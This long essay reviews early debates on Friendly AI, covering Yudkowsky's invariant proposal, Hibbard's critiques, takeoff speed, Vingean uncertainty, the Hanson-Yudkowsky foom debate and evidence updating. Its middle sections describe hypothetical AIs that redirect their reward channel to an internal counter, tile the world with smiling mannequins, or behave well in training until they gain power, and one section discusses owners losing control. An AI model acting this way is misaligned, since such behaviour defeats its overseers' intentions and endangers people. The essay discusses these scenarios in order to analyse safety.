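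A plot device changed his mind. For a science-fiction story that he never finished, he invented a physical effect that forces a certain outcome, and therefore also the earlier events that lead to it. Until then he had contrasted human intelligence, which looks ahead, with natural selection, which does not. The device was neither, and it made him ask what all three have in common. He concluded that each squeezes the future into "a narrow region of the possible", and he called anything that does this an optimization process. The definition requires neither wisdom nor wanting. An AI of this kind has a model that links actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes, and it will steer toward whatever the function ranks highest.

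He then reexamined the goal system he had designed in 1997. He decided that, to the extent it made sense at all, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and energy stores with no use.

No forecast had failed in the meantime. The world of 2002 looked just as it would have if his old view had been right, so the evidence favoured neither view. He changed his mind because of an argument. That is reasonable, since people can discover by thinking that a model does not imply what they thought it did, but it left others with nothing to check except the argument. Roko, a commenter on the 2008 essay, agreed that a machine built to maximise a fixed goal would not knowingly change it, but had seen no evidence that minds in general turn into such machines as they modify themselves. This is a fair objection to the claim that a superintelligence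 will keep its first goal. It does not support the view of 1998, because a mind whose goals drift has no particular reason to drift toward what is good for people.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky put the decisive moment in late 2002. He warned that he did not remember the order of events or even the year, and one reader thought that most of the events had happened about a year earlier. Before that moment, he wrote, he had accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but had believed that if people survived long enough to reach the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. He now concluded that he was not ready to write code, and that he should not proceed until he knew the result would be safe.

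Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought this plan was risky. He thought people who worked on safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected their work to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so they were unlikely to be the ones who built it. Another reader answered that there is no point in building a powerful AI sooner without knowing that the plan leads to a good outcome. Both may be right, in which case the careful builders would finish too late to use what they had learned.

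### From a definition to a proof

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) first set out the aim of Friendly AI at nearly book length. The aim was that any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans, including one far beyond the human level, would act in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. This ruled out safety measures that work only while the AI is not very intelligent or believes something false. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force.

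He gave an example of an AI guided by a standard rather than a list of right actions. On an imaginary planet, two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. Its builders would know the standard behind its choice, but could not say in advance which side it would choose. He wanted a perfect Friendly AI to go further and do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

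Yudkowsky also considered a standard objection, in which someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and it turns the solar system into computers to do so. He replied that the story is alarming only because everyone who hears it can tell that this would be unfriendly, and that if builders could make an AI that fully understood this human judgement, they might not need to compromise on the design. But an AI could understand that people would object and still have no goal that made their objections matter. His own account of optimization after 2002 implied this. By 2006 he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in the book that he would still call correct, although he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

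The later standard was much stricter. In the SL4 post *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) called a model "technical" if it makes sharp predictions, concentrating its probability on a tiny part of the space of possible outcomes. He said that builders of a Friendly AI should have an accurate technical model that puts essentially all of its probability on good outcomes. As an example of the care he had in mind, he cited Eric Drexler's design for a molecular computer, which had a calculated chance of failure of 10<sup>-64</sup>.

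He proposed to get this assurance from an invariant, a property that stays true however often the AI rewrites itself. The builders would prove that the AI keeps the property, and the AI would verify its own code. Testing each version would not be enough. If every rewrite carries an independent 1 percent chance of losing the property, the property has a 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent, chance of surviving 100 rewrites and about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000. A program that improves itself thousands of times needs an error rate per rewrite far lower than any practical number of tests could establish.

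Yudkowsky split the problem into four parts:

1. Specify a class of invariants for which such proofs are possible.
2. Given an invariant, design a self-improving AI that proves it will follow it.
3. Find a reliable method for translating a human intention into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

He admitted that he did not know how to do the third, and showed with an example why the first two are not enough. AIXI is a theoretical agent, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, that chooses actions to maximise a reward signal. Suppose someone built a practical version and proved that it would always maximise its "reward channel". The programmers intend this channel to be a big green button that people press when they are pleased. The AI might redirect the channel to a counter inside itself and run the counter up. The proof would still hold, because the counter fits the formal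 definition of a reward channel. Even if the button kept its role, the AI would arrange the future to keep the signal high, without regard for anything else, including human lives.

He tentatively proposed having the AI examine the whole process that created it, including its fallible programmers, and report anything that a person would call a mistake. He hoped to verify the link between intention and design with "say, 90% probability". This undermines the original aim, because even a perfect proof that the AI obeys the invariant would leave a 10 percent chance that the invariant does not match what the builders intended. The method is also partly circular, because an AI that can recognise what people would call a mistake already has much of the knowledge that the programmers could not write down.

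Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) attacked the proof itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Hibbard added Roger Penrose's argument that a machine tied to such a system must be less capable than a person, and concluded that Yudkowsky's AI would be too. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem does not show that this particular statement is unprovable, and programmers do prove properties of particular programs. Penrose's argument also requires human reasoning to be consistent, which nobody has shown. But Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that relies on a successor's proofs has trouble justifying its trust in the rules they share. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff were still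 working on this difficulty in 2013.

### Hibbard on owners and regulators

Hibbard (2003) thought that the builders' knowledge mattered less than who employed them. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, he argued that the most powerful AIs would run on the $5 billion computers of wealthy organisations, not on the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. Corporations would give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments would give theirs political and military power. Individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, but the organisations would learn of them, buy them or seize them. Hibbard believed that only a broad public movement that led to government regulation could make these organisations choose values that protected everyone.

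Hibbard also complained that the Singularity Institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, which would let a rich owner define them to suit itself. The AI could work out the official definition of friendliness only after it had become superintelligent and studied most of humanity, and nobody had specified what would guide its learning until then.

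Yudkowsky conceded the next day that the theory was incomplete and that a finished one would have to include a way to teach the AI. But on politics he answered, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could easily give it fair ones. People who fought over the values were therefore only fighting "over who gets to commit suicide", because without that knowledge they would get something they had not asked for, and everyone would die.

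Yudkowsky thought there was a low chance, *c*, that the first builders would produce an AI that wants what they intended. Hibbard wrote as though *c* could be fairly high. The value of *c* affects how much political pressure on the builders can help. Let *g* be the chance that, if they succeed, their intention is good for people in general. Leaving aside lucky accidents, the chance of a good outcome is *c* × *g*. If *c* is 5 percent, political pressure that raises *g* from 50 to 100 percent raises the chance of a good outcome by only 2.5 percentage points. If *c* is 90 percent, the same pressure raises it by 45 points.

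Yudkowsky also thought that *g* was already high for anyone competent enough to succeed, because he found it hard to believe that a person who had mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean". This is the least convincing part of his reply, because it is a guess about character and overlooks Hibbard's point that the people who understand the work may not be the ones who decide how it is used.

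Hibbard's best historical example was George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. According to Hibbard, the government threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised the work. Hibbard thought it would do the same to a small institute that was about to build true AI. But he noted that researchers later published a great deal of cryptography and that the government more or less gave up trying to stop them. The case suggests that a state can control an idea for a while but may not be able to keep that control.

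On 26 May 2003, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard replied that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, not on confidence that he had all the answers. He later wrote a draft regulation. His reply is a good reason to look for a regulation, but to predict that regulation would make AI safe, he would also need to explain how it would work.

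### Human happiness and tiny smiling faces

Hibbard proposed that the AI learn its values by reinforcement, repeating whatever behaviour earned it a reward. The reward would be human happiness as it appeared in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could earn this reward by giving people a drug, or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Worse, the AI would seem to work properly until it had the power to replace people with mannequins.

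When the subject came up again in June 2006, Yudkowsky gave an example. Trainers show an AI three human smiles, marked as good, and some dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. The AI becomes superintelligent and encounters galaxies, nanotechnological factories and smiley faces. "Smiling humans are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit all the original examples, and nothing in the new data shows which rule the trainers had in mind. The AI can easily tell a person from a smiley face, but it may still put both in the same class.

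Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously that a smiley face is not a human being. He argued that a mind intelligent enough to rule the world would surely learn this too, especially if its trainers rewarded it for agreeing with people's classifications. Yudkowsky replied that tiny speakers chirping approval might then satisfy such a mind just as well.

Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would know what people mean by "human", but its aims would still depend on which rule it learned in training, as Yudkowsky pointed out. The outcome is hard to predict because both rules produce the same behaviour early on. If an AI behaves well throughout its training, and would have done so under either rule, the likelihood ratio is again close to 1. Builders would need evidence from situations where the rules lead to different behaviour, or some way to inspect the rule itself.

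Hibbard thought that nobody could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, and that "more likely" was about the best anyone could claim. He also doubted that Yudkowsky's newer plan, collective volition, would produce an answer at all. Under this plan, an AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then act on it. Hibbard pointed out that a prediction gives a range of possible futures, and that there may be no wish common to all of them.

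### Takeoff speed

Goertzel thought the argument depended mostly on how quickly AI would advance. In a post of 23 May 2003, quoted in Hibbard's reply three days later, Goertzel called the division between believers in hard and soft takeoffs the "key point". If AI arrives gradually, governments can regulate it and experts can review one another's designs, as Hibbard wanted. If a radical insight lets one program shoot ahead, neither happens in time. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

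Hibbard agreed that timing mattered. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, because current research was making no real progress on connecting words such as "horse" to the sight, sound and smell of horses. He expected the Singularity to take years or decades more after that, since even a superintelligent machine would need a lot of experience to learn good judgement. Yudkowsky had guessed on 10 May that Hibbard's views assumed no hard takeoff. Hibbard had asked, "Where did this come from?", but the later post shows that the guess was correct.

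The argument about smiling faces would apply even in a slow takeoff, because an AI that follows the wrong rule may behave well for decades if it lacks the power to do otherwise. But a slow takeoff would help in another way, because many AIs would pass through a stage at which they were strong enough to do visible harm but too weak to take over, and people could learn from their failures.

Goertzel (2010) returned to the point in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He reconstructed the institute's argument that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design will probably take off fast, and that the result will probably be a mind at odds with fragile human values. He accepted the reasoning but not the premises.

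### Goertzel's three possibilities and Rogers's race

In February 2004 Goertzel had asked a more basic question, whether present choices affect the far future at all. He used "Transcension" for any fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, fast or slow. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, listed three possibilities:

1. Many different kinds of world could follow, and choices made now affect which one does.
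2. Whatever people do, mind and reality settle into the same basic state.
3. Humans merely join a domain that other minds already occupy, and how they get there makes no significant difference to it.

He wrote that he had "no idea how to assess the probabilities". Bostrom's track hypothesis, in which the outcome depends on the builders' values, is a version of the first. In the second and third, the only decision is whether to seek or avoid the change.

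People can conclude more than Goertzel did without knowing the probabilities. Suppose someone has already decided to build AI, and can make a good outcome more likely only if the first possibility is true. They should act as though it is true, because their effort makes no difference otherwise. The probabilities still matter for deciding how much effort to make and whether to build AI at all.

Goertzel did predict what might happen if a superintelligence pursued particular goals. If it maximised happiness alone, the universe might become one endless wave of pleasure with no real minds in it. If it maximised happiness and growth, he thought humanity would probably not continue, because matter could be made into something much happier than people. He therefore added a third value, the freedom of beings to choose for themselves, but allowed the other two to outweigh it.

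To compare the risks of such designs, he wanted research on "primitive" AIs that would still be much more advanced than any that existed. Experiments could help test the second possibility in particular, because if AIs with very different designs and training kept arriving at similar values, this would be evidence that minds tend toward a common state. But the experiments would have to assume that primitive AIs resemble superintelligences in the relevant way, and Yudkowsky denied that they do.

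In *Re: AI timeframes*, J. Andrew Rogers (2004) made a forecast without considering anyone's values. Stronger AI is worth more, so its owners have a reason to use and improve it. Rogers thought AI would be cheap to build and fairly easy to steal, so competitors would soon appear. An owner who keeps the AI secret and tightly controlled falls behind more aggressive rivals, while one who improves it as fast as possible stays ahead but soon has an AI too strong to control. Either way the owner loses control, and Rogers expected the average outcome to be almost the same.

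Rogers's forecast depends heavily on the low cost of entry. Hibbard expected the dangerous machines to cost billions, and if he was right, there would be fewer competitors and governments could watch them more easily. Rogers also assumed that the competitors could not agree to slow down. Even if Rogers was right on every point, we would know only that people would lose control, not what the uncontrolled AIs would do.

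### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky wanted builders to know almost everything about the outcome, so he had to answer Vinge's old argument that nobody can foresee what a much more intelligent mind will do. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* summarizes the argument as the claim that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would be one. The entry links to Yudkowsky's essay "Knowability of FAI" and replies that people may still be able to predict that a superintelligence will achieve its goals, if they can find out what those goals are.

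He worked this out most fully in *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Suppose Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster. A poor player trying to guess the next move can only look for the best one, so the guess for a given position is the same whichever of them is to play. Yet the poor player can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Or suppose a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport, even without knowing where the trip starts. The visitor need only assume that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city.

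Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, makes the point more precise with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move by Deep Blue, a human opponent assigns a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The opponent has the same expectations about either program's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes an unexpected move, it has probably found something better than the opponent could see, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

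This shows that beliefs about the result can contain information that beliefs about individual moves leave out. An opponent with unlimited computing power could work out every continuation and would not need the extra information, but real people do.

One reader of the 2008 essay objected that a pinball follows an unpredictable path and still ends up in the hole at the bottom, with no intelligence guiding it. Another reader gave a good answer. You can calculate where the ball ends up from the odds of each bounce, but you can't calculate that Kasparov will win from the odds of each of his moves unless you also know that he is trying to. A third reader thought the argument was ordinary control theory. We can predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C, but not when the heating will come on unless we know the weather. This makes the argument somewhat less mysterious but stronger, since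 it shows that such predictions work for quite simple machines.

The chess prediction also rests on a long record of past results, from which players' Elo ratings are calculated. A player rated *d* points higher has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>), counting a draw as half a point. This is 76 percent for a 200-point advantage and 91 percent for a 400-point advantage, calculated without any information about the moves. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligences, and the real world has no fixed rules to prevent the stronger side from being unlucky or making a mistake about physics.

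### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Yampolskiy's 2019 proof is meant to hold even when people know the system's final goals, but it concerns only specific actions, so it does not conflict with the chess argument. The proof has exceptions. Arbital notes that in a simple enough game people may already know the best play, and then no program can surprise them by playing better. The proof also assumes that people make predictions in their heads. Someone with a copy of a chess program can predict its next move by running the copy, without getting any better at chess.

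Yampolskiy drew a more ambitious conclusion about safety, that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", although people can still make AI safer. This does not follow from the proof. A programmer can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order without predicting which items it will compare. Yudkowsky's invariant was supposed to work the same way, by holding for every action the AI might take. Yampolskiy also cited Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some interesting property. But builders only need to find one program that they can prove safe.

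Yampolskiy is probably right that complete certainty is impossible, but Yudkowsky's 2005 post contains better reasons for believing this. Hardware can fail, and a perfect proof may be about the wrong property.

### When nobody knows the goal

The chess argument has a more serious limit, which Yudkowsky stated himself: people can predict Kasparov's result because they know what he is trying to do. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a 2025 version of the argument on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the chess program Stockfish 17 instead of Kasparov. It explains that as AIs become more intelligent, it gets easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward", but this helps a forecaster only if somebody knows the destination.

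Suppose an AI has one of two goals, A or B, and the world goes on as before if it fails. The table shows how the forecast changes with the AI's ability and with what the forecaster knows.

| | A happens | B happens | World goes on as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak AI (succeeds 10% of the time), goals equally likely** | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| **Strong AI (succeeds 99% of the time), goals equally likely** | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
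| **Strong AI, 95% likely to have goal A** | 94% | 5% | 1% |

A more capable AI makes the future easier to predict for a forecaster who knows its goal. Without that knowledge, the future becomes harder to predict, because the forecaster can no longer safely assume that little will change. Vinge could therefore be right about outside observers, and Yudkowsky right about builders who had solved all four of his problems.

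Even saying that an AI has a goal may assume too much. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a later post on LessWrong, argues that a trained chess program is not really trying to win, because it gets no reward for winning, does not connect successive positions as parts of the same game, and never looks for more games to play. We can still predict that it will win, but the example shows how little that prediction tells us about what a program would do outside the game, where a superintelligence would operate.

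Arbital suggests that some forecasts are possible without knowing an AI's goal. People who found a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved electricity efficiently, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for. Energy and materials are useful for almost any purpose, so a superintelligence would probably gather them. Yudkowsky had roughly this in mind in 1998 when he asked whether superintelligences would need the atoms in human bodies. We can use this reasoning to predict what they would collect, but not how much they would leave for people, because that depends on their goal.

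The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute is now called, makes a bolder forecast in *The problem* (2025). It accepts that nobody can predict the specifics, but argues that most possible goals an AI could have would be very bad for people. If so, not knowing the AI's goal is no reason to give good and bad outcomes equal odds, just as not knowing the winning lottery number doesn't give a ticket a 50 percent chance.

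Builders choose a design and a training method in the hope of getting a particular result, whereas the comparison assumes they pick a goal more or less at random from all the possible ones. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often the methods people actually use produce the goals they intended. Between 2001 and 2006, no one had an AI capable enough to test this.

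## Efforts to compare and test the models since 2007

Without such an AI, the writers could still try to state their disagreements precisely enough for later events to provide evidence for one side or the other. Several such attempts began in 2007.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

In September 2007, Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools in a short post (MIRI, 2007). He was annoyed that people kept mixing them into "Singularity paste". Each school has a core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

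| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accelerating Change** | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from their own past | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil |
| **Event Horizon** | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the resulting future will be different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind can predict a superhuman one, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
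| **Intelligence Explosion** | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another. Someone can easily believe that technology is accelerating, that it will soon produce smarter minds, and that those minds will produce smarter ones still. The strong claims conflict in pairs:

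- **Accelerating Change and Event Horizon.** A forecaster who extends Moore's law to 2099, long past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, claims to know something about a world that nobody is supposed to be able to predict.
- **Accelerating Change and Intelligence Explosion.** The same forecaster assumes that the old curve will continue after machines take over the research. On the Intelligence Explosion view, progress should then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and leave the curve behind.
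- **Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion.** Anyone who expects intelligence to surge to its physical limits is predicting something about the aftermath. This conflict is milder, because knowing that a mind will become very powerful does not tell anyone what it will do.

The division has the same purpose as Porter's scenario matrix, and it provides a way to test two of the schools against each other. If progress jumps above its trend when machines begin to do the research, that would be evidence for the Intelligence Explosion and against the strong form of Accelerating Change.

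But the division into three schools leaves out More and Hanson. More expected institutions to hold progress back, and Hanson expected a sudden speed-up of the whole economy that did not require any mind smarter than a person. A test among the three schools could therefore favour one of them even if More or Hanson was right. Vinge also fits poorly as an advocate of absolute unpredictability, because in 1998 he had defended only the weaker claim of "qualitatively less understandable".

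### Vinge on a future without a Singularity

In February 2007, Vinge gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. In it, he tried to describe what would count against his own view. He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. If it didn't happen, he expected the reason to be the one he had given in 1998, a failure to master very complex software.

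Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and listed its symptoms. Big software projects meant to use the growing power of hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until their owners have to abandon them. Nobody can make good use of faster chips, so demand for them falls and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law then ends for economic reasons, although physics would allow further progress. Data storage is among the last things to stagnate, which leaves the world with enormous databases and no software that can properly exploit them.

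He then outlined three long-term futures that might follow: a return to nuclear confrontation, a golden age, and a cycle of disasters and recoveries. He thought planning beyond the next fifty years could be very useful in such a world, but that a Singularity would make it nearly useless.

The list is a better test than a predicted date because people could start checking it at once instead of waiting until 2030. Some symptoms are much better evidence than others. A few more failures of large software projects would be weak evidence, because such projects often fail whether or not a Singularity is coming. A lasting fall in demand for faster chips would be far stronger evidence, since Vinge expected the opposite on the way to a Singularity. But the list covers only one way he could be wrong. If the software worked but society absorbed it slowly, as More expected, there would be no sudden break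 and none of the symptoms would appear.

### Could one project pull far ahead?

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky used Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, to resume their argument from ten years earlier. They mainly disputed whether a single AI could become overwhelmingly powerful before the rest of the world could catch up. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts; "foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise to great power.

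Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools that help to improve one another, spends millions improving them, and keeps the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build rapidly improving tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Few people had understood computers, the century's most powerful invention, so early or so well. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without having become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson again argued that progress takes many small insights, which usually accumulate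 in a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason to expect more from a small team of AIs.

The comparison astonished Yudkowsky. He thought the important factor was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. A computer mouse makes an engineer's work easier without changing the engineer's brain, but an AI that improves its own code becomes a better programmer. Both men could therefore explain why Engelbart failed, so the case provides little evidence for one view over the other.

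Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads grow when success depends on a few crucial choices, or when past wins make the next one easier. They shrink when rivals can copy one another or need one another's products. He said the first form of life seems to have eliminated every alternative, while the gains from farming and industry were more evenly spread, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added several. This was probably the most useful part of the debate, because it produced a list of factors that people could look for in a real AI industry.

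Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much else, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. A single observation with a likelihood ratio of 11 would move a person from 1 percent (odds of 1:99) to 10 percent (1:9), but they argued for weeks without finding one.

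### Tested abstractions and new situations

Hanson thought the disagreement was largely about abstractions, the features a forecaster keeps when ignoring everything else. The relevant features depend on the question, so a hammer's length and head weight matter for working out how hard it hits, while its colour and texture matter for deciding whether it would look good on a wall. He considered the economics of growth the right source of abstractions for machine minds, because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing its ideas on other systems that grow by accumulating knowledge. MinibearRex (2012) summarised Hanson's post "Test Near, Apply Far" on LessWrong as advice to avoid inventing abstractions that apply only to far-off things.

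Yudkowsky replied that the right method depends on the problem:

- If people understand every part precisely, they can calculate a result that nobody has ever seen, such as the path of the first Moon rocket.
- If a problem resembles many earlier ones, the record of how those turned out is a better guide than a detailed plan.
- If the underlying causes have changed, that record fails too. Forecasters can then only picture the causes and draw rough conclusions where the arguments are lopsided. He called this the "Weak Inside View".

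He put AI in the last group. He still expected progress to speed up once far faster minds replaced human engineers, but he would not say by how much. He admitted it had never occurred to him that his theory should produce numbers until Hanson proposed comparing it with past growth rates.

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was the first molecule that copied itself. The universe had contained nothing similar for billions of years, so nobody could have foreseen birds or squirrels by extending earlier trends. He conceded that he might not have foreseen them either. The example shows that extrapolation can fail badly, but not that picturing the causes would have worked. He also found it hard to think of any historical case in which the two methods gave conflicting predictions, so his own method had no record to judge it by.

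Yudkowsky asked Hanson how anyone could have anticipated human intelligence using only abstractions tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to anticipate it reasonably well. His own historical evidence was also limited to three or four changes of growth mode, and he estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that the next change would not fit the series.

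### How each man explained the disagreement

Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky differed over how much to trust their own analysis. Hanson applied standard methods to an unusual topic and accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that success was many decades away. Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had worked out himself, which few other people used.

Yudkowsky gave his explanation in December 2008, writing that Hanson's models contained many "little black boxes", workers much like humans but cheaper and more numerous. He wanted to open the boxes and ask what happens when someone makes a brain bigger, faster or better designed. He pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human. He also doubted that Hanson's real objection was to untested abstractions, because Hanson's own model of an economy with machine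 workers was no better tested.

The two explanations are compatible. A model that assumes every worker has roughly human abilities cannot produce an explosion in ability, whatever evidence it uses. Yudkowsky's model could produce one, but he had no measurements of how much a better design improves a mind's abilities. The two men debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and still disagreed.

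In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, began with six points on which he and Goertzel agreed, including that general AI was likely in this century and would transform the world. But he suspected that they disagreed about how to reason, and they spent their opening exchanges on that question. Muehlhauser wanted to approximate the laws of probability as closely as possible. Goertzel used probability in his own AI but replied that the mathematical arguments for treating it as the one correct method assume unlimited computing power.

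### Returns on cognitive investment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to frame the dispute around a common quantity, how much further improvement an AI gets when it invests one improvement in its own thinking. He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

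Fermi's *k* was 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late. With the same *k* from prompt neutrons alone, the neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Each time the team pulled a control rod out a little further, the neutron level rose and then settled. Someone extrapolating from the graph would have expected the level to settle again after the last pull, but Fermi announced beforehand that it would keep rising. He could predict this because he had a theory of what happened inside the pile, and Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had such a theory of minds.

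He then described three possibilities for AI:

- ***k* below 1.** Every gain leads to a smaller one and progress fizzles out. If successive gains are 10, 5 and 2.5 points, *k* is one half. In Yudkowsky's scenario, millions of copies of a genius achieve so little more than one copy that nobody finds them worth building.
- ***k* slightly above 1.** AIs gradually take over more of the economy's mental work, and growth speeds up slowly enough for people to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
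- ***k* well above 1, with fast returns.** An AI rewrites its software or gets hold of more computers, and reinvests the gains before anyone has had to build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky proposed that people on every side write down formulas for these returns and identify which ones are inconsistent with history. His own evidence for high returns included human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified".

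The proposal improved on exchanging analogies because people who disagree about a number can look for ways to measure it. But nobody knew how to measure *k* for an AI in 2013, and *k* need not stay constant. An AI's *k* might start at 2 and fall below 1 once the AI has used up the easy improvements. People would then have to argue about how much the AI would improve before that happened.

### AlphaGo Zero

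A possible test came in October 2017, when the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero. This program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky argued that the Go result favoured his side, because a fairly simple design had overtaken centuries of human expertise within days, whereas Hanson had expected powerful AI to need a great many separate parts and a large stock of knowledge. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had not foreseen the result either, and said reality had turned out more extreme than his own position. Hanson answered that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. He said Go was one more such task, and a machine able to do most human jobs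 might still need a huge number of tools.

Yudkowsky was right that AlphaGo Zero's result was evidence against needing a great deal of human knowledge, at least in games. It had much less to do with recursive improvement, because the program did not redesign itself. Neither man had said beforehand how likely he considered such a program by 2017, so nobody could calculate a likelihood ratio, and each was free to judge the strength of the evidence after seeing it.

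### Why people changed their minds so slowly

Suppose two people do agree on what every observation means. One starts with odds of 9:1 on model A, or 90 percent, and the other with odds of 1:9, or 10 percent. They see five independent observations, each 1.2 times as probable under model B as under model A. Together, the observations favour B by a factor of 1.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 2.5. The first person's probability for A falls to about 78 percent, or odds of 3.6:1, and the second person's falls to about 4 percent. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has shrunk only from 80 percentage points to 74.

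One observation that favours B by a factor of 100 would have left their probabilities for A at about 8 percent and 0.1 percent, which is agreement for most purposes. It would take 26 of the weaker observations to have as much effect. If the first person thinks the five weaker observations favour A as strongly as the second thinks they favour B, the first person's probability for A rises to 96 percent and the second's falls to 4 percent, so the same events increase their disagreement. Something like this happened with AlphaGo Zero.

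The writers also predicted different variables. Kurzweil followed the price of computing, Max More the speed at which organisations change, Hanson the growth of the world economy, and Yudkowsky the returns on improving a mind. An unexpected change in one variable seldom contradicts a forecast of another. The most important tests also come late, because nobody can see how fast an AI improves after surpassing human researchers until one has surpassed them.

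When a forecast fails, the failure can count more against a side assumption than against the model. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure of a model and, independently, 50 percent sure that a project will get enough money. If both are true, a certain machine will exist by 2010; otherwise it will not. If 2010 passes without the machine, the person should lower their confidence in the model to 67 percent and in the funding to 17 percent. Confidence in the funding falls further because it was lower to begin with. This is sound reasoning, but someone who can always find another doubtful assumption may hold on to a model for a very long time.

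*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that the economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from identical probabilities, and who know each other's current ones, cannot keep disagreeing. Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew the result, and Yudkowsky mentioned during the debate that people like them were not supposed to disagree persistently. But the theorem does not apply to two people who start at 90 percent and 10 percent if those numbers don't come from a shared earlier probability.

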